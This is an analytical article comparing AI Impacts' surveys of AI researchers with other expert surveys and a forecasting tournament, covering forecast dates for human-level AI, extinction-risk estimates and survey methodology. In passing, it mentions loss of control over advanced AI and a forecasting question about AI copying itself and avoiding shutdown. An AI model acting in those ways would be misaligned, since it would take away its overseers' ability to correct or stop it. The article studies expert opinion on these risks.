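# AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers compared with other expert surveys and forecasts

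## What the AI Impacts surveys ask and what they have found

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are one of the main sources of forecasts about when machines will match human abilities and how likely a disastrous outcome is. The other main sources are forecasting tournaments, in which experts forecast alongside people with a record of accurate prediction, and websites that pool their users' predictions. The longest-running survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

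The two most widely cited results from the 2023 survey are a 50% chance that machines will be able to outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or a similar outcome. The date shifts by decades when the question is worded differently. The risk estimate has varied less, but critics doubt that the researchers who answered represent the field.

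AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain venues to take its surveys, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 those venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and almost all the questions were the same in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

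The table gives the size of all four surveys, and the dates and risk figures from the first three. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are AI Impacts' two descriptions of human-level AI. A 50% date is the year by which the group as a whole gives an event an even chance of happening. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

| Survey | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
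|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, about 4,270 people | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | six venues, about 20,000 people | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | top AI venues | 1,580 | – | – | – | – |

AI Impacts published its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2026. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the shift toward earlier dates seen in 2023 continued.

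### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions used in the 2023 survey. High-level machine intelligence exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor arrives when every occupation is fully automatable.

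Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as soon as machines could do it, even if no employer uses them. For the HLMI question, respondents are also to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so anyone who expects a world war to set research back, for example, should leave that out of the forecast.

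The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. On an ordinary reading, full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 10% dates were closer together, at 2027 and 2037. The gap between the 50% dates is not limited to one sample, since it also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

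Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer some possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question includes the condition about undisrupted science. That could explain some delay, but respondents would have to expect very long setbacks for it to explain seven decades. Another is the set of questions that comes before the FAOL question. Respondents first estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to go. Thinking about an occupation that is so hard to automate may well lead them to give a later year. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may inadvertently forecast adoption despite the instruction.

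Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely moved, while the FAOL date became 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date became 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 HLMI date as 2059; small changes to AI Impacts' code and data cleaning later made it 2060.)

The obvious explanation for the 2023 fall is the events between the two surveys, including the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider pool of venues seems to have contributed little, since Grace and colleagues found that the added venues had no notable effect on opinion. But the 2023 respondents' forecasts for 32 narrower tasks were only one year earlier on average than those from 2022, and 11 were later. So that year's news changed views about the distant end point far more than views about the steps toward it, which is a little odd if the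 end point is just the last step.

### How the answers become one date

The year 2047 is the result of a calculation, and few respondents, perhaps none, wrote it down. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the calculation, which runs as follows.

1. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them get the *fixed-probabilities* form of the question and say how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get the *fixed-years* form and say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the last period is 50 years.) Each person keeps the same form throughout the survey.
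2. AI Impacts turns the three points into a continuous curve, F(t), which gives that person's probability that the event has happened by time t. The curve comes from the gamma family of distributions. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 1, and two parameters fix its shape. The software picks the parameters that make the sum of the squared misses, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², as small as possible.
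3. For every future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all the individual curves: F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N. For HLMI in 2023, N was 1,714.
4. The 50% date is the year in which this averaged curve reaches one half.

The mean in the third step is the ordinary average, which can be far from the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. The median is 10%, but the mean is about 38% because the two high answers pull it up. Averaging the years themselves would be more sensitive to extreme answers. Among people whom AI Impacts asked for the number of years until HLMI was 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

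Those raw figures are in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published on its site. Tom Adamczewski changed three parts of the calculation, and some changes affected the results much more than others.

One criticism concerned the gamma curve, which has two parameters and so cannot in general pass through three points. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. In one of them, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that passed through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed.

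Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean had a larger effect, mostly at the two ends. The probability that the event would happen by an early date fell and the probability that it would happen by a late date rose, so the group looked more confident about the timing. The separate 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL stayed close to the published ones. Adamczewski says his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low".

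The largest change came from treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Including the FAOL answers therefore accounts for almost all of the 26-year shift in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073.

Adamczewski's argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, which gives a date of 2073, is partly about how people use the numbers. In a small sample of citations, seven papers reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave FAOL alone. Readers of those six would not learn from them that the same survey also produced a date of 2116 for FAOL. But if the FAOL answers come from people who misread the question as being about adoption, pooling carries their mistake into the combined date. The case for 2073 therefore depends on both groups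 having understood what AI Impacts was asking.

Adamczewski would prefer that nobody quote a single year, and the spread of the answers supports this view. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Under the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and does not reach 80% until 2843. The curve is so flat that a shift of a few percentage points moves the 50% date by decades, which is probably a good part of why the FAOL date has changed so much between surveys.

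### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The two forms of question in the first step produce different curves, though they should produce the same one. In 2023, people who answered the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who answered the fixed-years form put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

The effect is just as clear in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap is larger for FAOL. The first group's median for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the second group's median chance within 50 years was 10%.

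The survey assigned the two forms at random, so the difference must come from the wording. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore something of a compromise between two answers seventeen years apart. A survey using only one of the forms could get a very different date from the same researchers.

This problem does not explain the fall since 2022. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in both years, and even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

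### Four questions about extinction

For the risk questions, respondents type in a percentage, and AI Impacts reports the median without fitting curves. There are two kinds of risk question, and nearly every respondent answers one of each.

In the older kind of question, first used in 2016, respondents suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives the medians as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately, so together they need not match any one respondent's answers.

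The newer kind of question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has three versions, and each respondent gets one at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 defense of the survey's methods, gives the wordings and the medians.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
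| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |

Grace concludes that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more however the question is worded. That seems right, but the table also shows how rough the numbers are. Extinction through losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet its median was twice as high, apparently because spelling out a mechanism makes the outcome easier to believe in. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question should have lowered the median at least a little, but it stayed the same. Many respondents are probably choosing between round numbers, and the difference between 5% and 10% should not carry much weight.

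The answers also include a long tail of high estimates. For the version about AI advances with no time limit, the 1,321 respondents gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

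It is less certain what respondents were picturing. Grace acknowledges that some of them wrote in risks other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those risks. News stories that reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what respondents had said.

### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 did not take the survey. Grace (2024) summarized the findings in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One commenter there worried that the many AI researchers who do not seem very concerned about the technology's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. This would be non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Scientific American's *AI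 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports one known case, in which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions, objected to their framing and declined to take part.

In her October 2025 reply, Grace argued that a response rate of 15% is about normal for a mailing of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but led its author to expect only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace also argued that most people who declined would not have known that the survey asked about catastrophe. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and a recipient who opened the survey without answering could see only three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction.

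The unworried also did not leave in large numbers once they saw those questions. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least concerned, and so were another 5% who skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then be at what now look like the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, and the answer at both is still 5%.

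Her best argument that worried researchers did not skew the result comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", so at most roughly 10% work on AI safety professionally. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If worried researchers had been more likely to respond and had raised the median, excluding them should have lowered it.

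This refutes the cruder charge that activists produced the result. It is a weaker reply to the commenter's version, which was about people who didn't respond. Among people who have barely thought about AI risk, those willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI may still differ from those who delete the email. Sorting the responses can't rule that out. Grace accepts that some bias must remain, and suggests measuring it by paying some people far more than the usual $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently.

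AI Impacts' limited information about the researchers who did not respond points in more than one direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate. They expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, and their median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment were higher, so a fuller response from them would have made the survey's results more alarming.

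The dates have been defended less than the risk figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the HLMI date earlier. As Grace reports it, the check on people who had thought little about the subject covers only the risk questions.

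People who type "5%" may mean something much smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, got far lower extinction estimates from a group it asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her result, because a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would have put 0 or 1.

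## Other surveys of AI experts, from 2009 to 2026

AI Impacts cannot know how the researchers who did not respond to its surveys would have answered. Other surveys provide a partial check on its results, because their organizers invited different people and described human-level AI in different words. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on human-level AI, the first from 1972. Most of the group forecasts for its arrival fell between 2035 and 2050. Since 2016, the year of AI Impacts' first survey, most have fallen between 2040 and 2070.

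Respondents to the earlier surveys were more confident, probably because the organizers asked smaller and more enthusiastic groups about a milestone that was easier for machines to reach. Researchers are unlikely to have lost confidence while machine learning was advancing so fast.

### Enthusiasts and the most-cited authors

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities. The survey used four milestones rather than a single definition of human-level AI: passing a Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation), matching a third-grade pupil, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human abilities.

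AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 50% date is 21 years earlier than AI Impacts' 2016 date for HLMI. Part of the difference comes from the Turing test being an easier milestone, since a machine that can hold a convincing conversation might still be unable to do most jobs.

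Respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), the survey's popular summary, reports that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years and 38% expected third-grade ability in the same period, a difference of one person among 21 respondents. The shares were close, although one might expect a machine to manage third grade well before it could fool an adult.

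Respondents gave those answers assuming no new funding. Baum and colleagues also asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion for research, which moved the dates by only a few years. Perhaps respondents thought the field lacked ideas more than money. It is hard to be sure, because a typo gave the sum as $1 billion in some places, and a budget a hundred times smaller should affect the answers.

The bigger problem is that the respondents were surveyed at AGI-09, a conference for people working directly toward AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to attend, and AI Impacts calls the attendees "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about dates. Most of the 21 respondents were doing AI research, though they also included six doctoral students and a patent attorney. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) had the same weakness, since it questioned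 participants at another small conference. Its median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, and the announcement of the results described the respondents as "a self selected group".

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to overcome this problem by polling four groups in 2012 and 2013. They released the results in 2014 and published the full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. Like AI Impacts, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they defined it as a machine that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. That is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' requirement that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates in the table are medians and the risk figures are means.

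| Group | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| People at two AGI conferences in 2012 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All 170 respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

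(AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors. Those are the figures for all respondents, apparently copied into the wrong row.)

People usually quote the combined 50% date of 2040, but three of the four groups gave dates of 2048 or later. The combined date was earlier because so many attendees of the AGI conferences replied. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors, 10% for the Greek association and 31% overall, so they supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Inviting fewer of them could have changed the combined date by several years.

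How respondents were recruited seems to have mattered even more for the risk figures. People at the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. Both groups are small (29 authors replied), so the exact ratio is unreliable, but noise alone seems unlikely to produce a gap that large.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after HLMI there would be superintelligence, which they described as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer across all respondents was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The medians among the most-cited authors were lower, at 5% and 50%.

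Much of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 18% risk figure and the 5% from AI Impacts' 2016 survey arises because the first is a mean and the second a median. On AI Impacts' own 2023 question about extinction from AI advances, the mean was about three times the median. The question wording also differs between the two surveys, so the lower figure in 2016 is weak evidence that experts had become less concerned.

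The invitation may have had some effect too. Müller and Bostrom asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", which is a sensible way to reach skeptics. But the same letter said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could guess what interested the organizers. AI Impacts, by contrast, keeps any mention of risk out of its invitations.

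The effect of the audience is hard to isolate when each survey asks different questions. The closest thing to a clean comparison is a 2018 survey led by Ross Gruetzemacher, which AI Impacts lists with 164 respondents. It asked the same questions at two general AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at one on human-level AI. People at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates. The suspicion about AGI-09 was therefore reasonable, although not every group of enthusiasts will be early by the same amount.

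### An easier question with the same answer

AI Impacts did not run a survey between 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues partly filled the gap in 2019 with a survey that closely followed the AI Impacts design. They wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 20% responded, about the same as the 21% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. After they removed people who had skipped the forecasting questions or given impossible answers, 296 were left. Respondents had somewhat weaker citation records than nonrespondents and were more likely to work at universities.

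Zhang and colleagues mainly changed the definition. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They called this *human-level* machine intelligence, which has the same initials as AI Impacts' *high-level* machine intelligence but is easier to reach, because machines can fail at nearly a tenth of the tasks, only have to beat the median worker, and don't have to be cheap.

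| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2060 |

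The 2019 date is almost the same as those from 2016 and 2022, although an easier target should come sooner. Like AI Impacts, Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, but they then took the median of each of the curve's two parameters instead of averaging the probabilities. Applying this method to the 2016 answers changed that year's date to 2058. They concluded that opinion had been stable.

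AI Impacts thinks the rewording makes much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own. This seems right for the HLMI date. If the question got easier and the date stayed the same, the 2060 figure could mean either that researchers had become more pessimistic and the easier wording hid it, or that they had not changed their minds and the wording made no difference.

For a second sample, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the original definition. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their earlier answers, and their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts' objection does not apply here because the wording and the people were the same. Taken at face value, this supports the idea that researchers had become more pessimistic.

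But 49 people is a very small sample, and the shift was not statistically significant. AI Impacts used the original definition again in 2022 and got 2060. For the shift to be real, researchers would have had to push the date back by more than a decade and then bring it forward again within three years. More plausibly, the shift was mostly noise and the easier definition had little effect.

That would be surprising if respondents had weighed every clause of the definition, but they probably did not. In Gruetzemacher's survey, the same people gave separate forecasts for machines able to do 90% and 99% of human tasks, and the median dates for a 50% chance were 25 and 50 years away. So people distinguish the two when they see both. Someone who sees only one definition may answer a vaguer question about when AI will be roughly as good as we are. If so, fine differences between definitions affect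 results across surveys less than they should, though this is a guess based on a few results.

A different wording effect did recur in the 2019 survey. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked to give a probability for each year. AI Impacts found a gap of about the same size in 2023. Because two teams found the effect using different definitions, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire.

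Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. They made up only 14% of the people who answered the second time, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This may be why the group of 49 gave a slightly later date than the full sample even in 2016.

For narrower tasks, the 2019 forecasts were often much earlier than those in the 2016 survey. The best-known example is an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller, for which Zhang and colleagues report a 50% date of 2034, against 2059 in the 2016 survey. They suggest that new language models may explain the change. Some of the 25-year difference may come from the method, because the 2059 date comes from the reanalysis of the 2016 survey. The original paper on that survey gave 2049, and a drop of 15 years from that date would still be large.

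Between 2016 and 2019, forecasts for several tasks moved earlier while the forecast date for human-level AI did not change, the reverse of what happened in 2023. Researchers do not seem to derive their date for human-level AI from their forecasts for individual tasks.

The median respondent in 2019 put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 2%, lower than the 5% AI Impacts found in 2016 and again in 2022. The other medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good on balance, 16% for neutral and 10% for bad on balance, all close to the 2016 figures. The 2019 survey's easier definition might have contributed to the lower estimate, since a machine that is better than the median worker at most jobs sounds less dangerous than one that is better than everyone at everything. The difference is also small, given that many people seem to pick their answer from a few round numbers.

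Both teams' calculations use gamma curves, which always rise towards 100%, so they can't represent a respondent who thinks human-level AI may never arrive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 of their 170 respondents answered "never". A median of the raw answers can count these respondents as later than everyone else, but the fitted curves can't, which is a good reason to distrust the late end of the group forecasts.

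### Asking what worries researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, chose not to ask for dates or probabilities of catastrophe. They argue that forecasting questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a single headline number hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. They also object to AI Impacts' extinction question because it doesn't let respondents frame the risks differently. Their survey was mostly about attitudes and included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

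The survey ran in June and July 2024, the same year as AI Impacts' fourth survey and before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. The team published its first results in 2025. Tech Brew (2025) quoted the team's complaint that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

This survey had 4,260 people in its final analysis, which made it bigger than any of AI Impacts' four. But in the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls the survey's methods worse in most ways that matter. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her 2023 survey, and says the organizers selected the population themselves without being transparent about it. She also points out that they left out 20% of the completed surveys and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

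O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started it (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). Grace's 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. Measured the same way, Grace's response rate was therefore two to three times as high, rather than almost four times. Unlike O'Donovan's team, Grace also paid participants.

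Grace's 2025 complaint about selection is now somewhat weaker, because the 2026 paper explains its selection process adequately. The team listed everyone who had written a paper posted in four AI categories of an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, about 165,000 people, and invited a random sample of them. The analysis included only people who had ticked the consent box. This method covers a broader population than AI Impacts' top venues, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team accepts that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

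Only 3% of the answers to the open question were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common topic at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues corrects the impression that most AI researchers are deeply worried about extinction, but it doesn't contradict AI Impacts' median of 5%. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe some day and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask the wider population they surveyed for a probability, so their results can't test the 5% figure.

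The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk, but an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went into a separate category, which had 1% of answers. AI Impacts' question covers extinction and disempowerment together. Alignment and control had another 4%, advanced AI 2% and unspecified safety fears 1.6%. Together these categories make up at most 12% of answers, and probably less, since one answer could go into as many as three categories. That would put worries about powerful AI level with malicious use, though merging the various kinds of misuse would raise their share too.

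The two surveys had fairly similar results on whether AI will be good or bad overall. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

O'Donovan and colleagues' closest question to a forecast was whether AGI is inevitable, and they did not define AGI. About 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Similarly, of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the people at AGI conferences were the most worried and gave the earliest dates. A survey that recruits believers in AGI is therefore likely to produce both shorter timelines and higher risk estimates.

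## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and expert panel

AI Impacts' survey takes about fifteen minutes, and respondents don't have to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took much longer, running from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

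Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (2023) that the group included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters earned that record mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within about two years. It is unclear how well their skill carries over to questions about AI or to forecasts for 2100.

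After months of argument, the AI experts' final estimates were fairly close to AI Impacts' 5%, and the superforecasters' were far below it. The two groups did not reach a shared estimate, which would have been a useful check on the surveys.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone and then joined teams. Each team wrote a shared document with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the points on which members still disagreed. Experts and superforecasters exchanged views directly at a later stage. The published medians are from the final stage, after everyone had been able to read and answer other people's arguments.

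An ordinary tournament rewards accuracy, so its organizers have to wait for events to settle each question. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that this works badly for existential risk because feedback comes so slowly. It would also be impossible to reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and more accurate predictions of others' forecasts earned better scores. The institute also offered prizes for good written reasons.

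In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. That could be a reason to trust the lower estimates, since someone who understands other people's reasoning well may also judge the evidence well. But the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may only show that they know one another's views.

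### What the two groups forecast

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results. The table gives the medians for superforecasters and for AI experts.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

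A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of all humans within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The AGI question gave no technical definition of AGI. Participants predicted whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had polled experts with Müller, would affirm that AGI existed.

Only five AI experts answered the AGI question. The medians for experts of every kind, including specialists in nuclear weapons and disease, were 3%, 45.5% and 85%, based on only 12 to 15 people. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives a 50% date of about 2056 for all experts and 2077 for superforecasters. The experts' date is close to the 2060 estimate for HLMI from AI Impacts' survey conducted the same year.

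A second question did define its target. It asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar's post has the sizes of the two groups the wrong way round.)

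When the institute asked the superforecasters about AGI directly in a survey after the tournament, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070, compared with about 42% on the straight-line reading of their Bostrom forecasts. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound transformation. That explains some of the difference, but carelessness probably played a part too. The same people gave a median 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which would be impossible if each forecaster had been consistent.

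So the extra time and incentives did not remove the contradictions that AI Impacts finds in its surveys, or guarantee accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress.

### Why the groups hardly converged

The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, concludes that neither group changed the other's views much.

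The spread of the superforecasters' dates for the four-part AI system narrowed by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the nine AI experts who answered widened by 35%. This looks more like the superforecasters settling on a shared view than like the two groups learning from each other.

In the discussion under the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing slow written exchanges, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These are good reasons to think a better-run debate might have gone differently.

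The Forecasting Research Institute tested that idea in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

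The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Poor engagement therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

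The institute also asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. An unexpected answer could change their estimates much more, but no single result seemed likely to resolve the disagreement.

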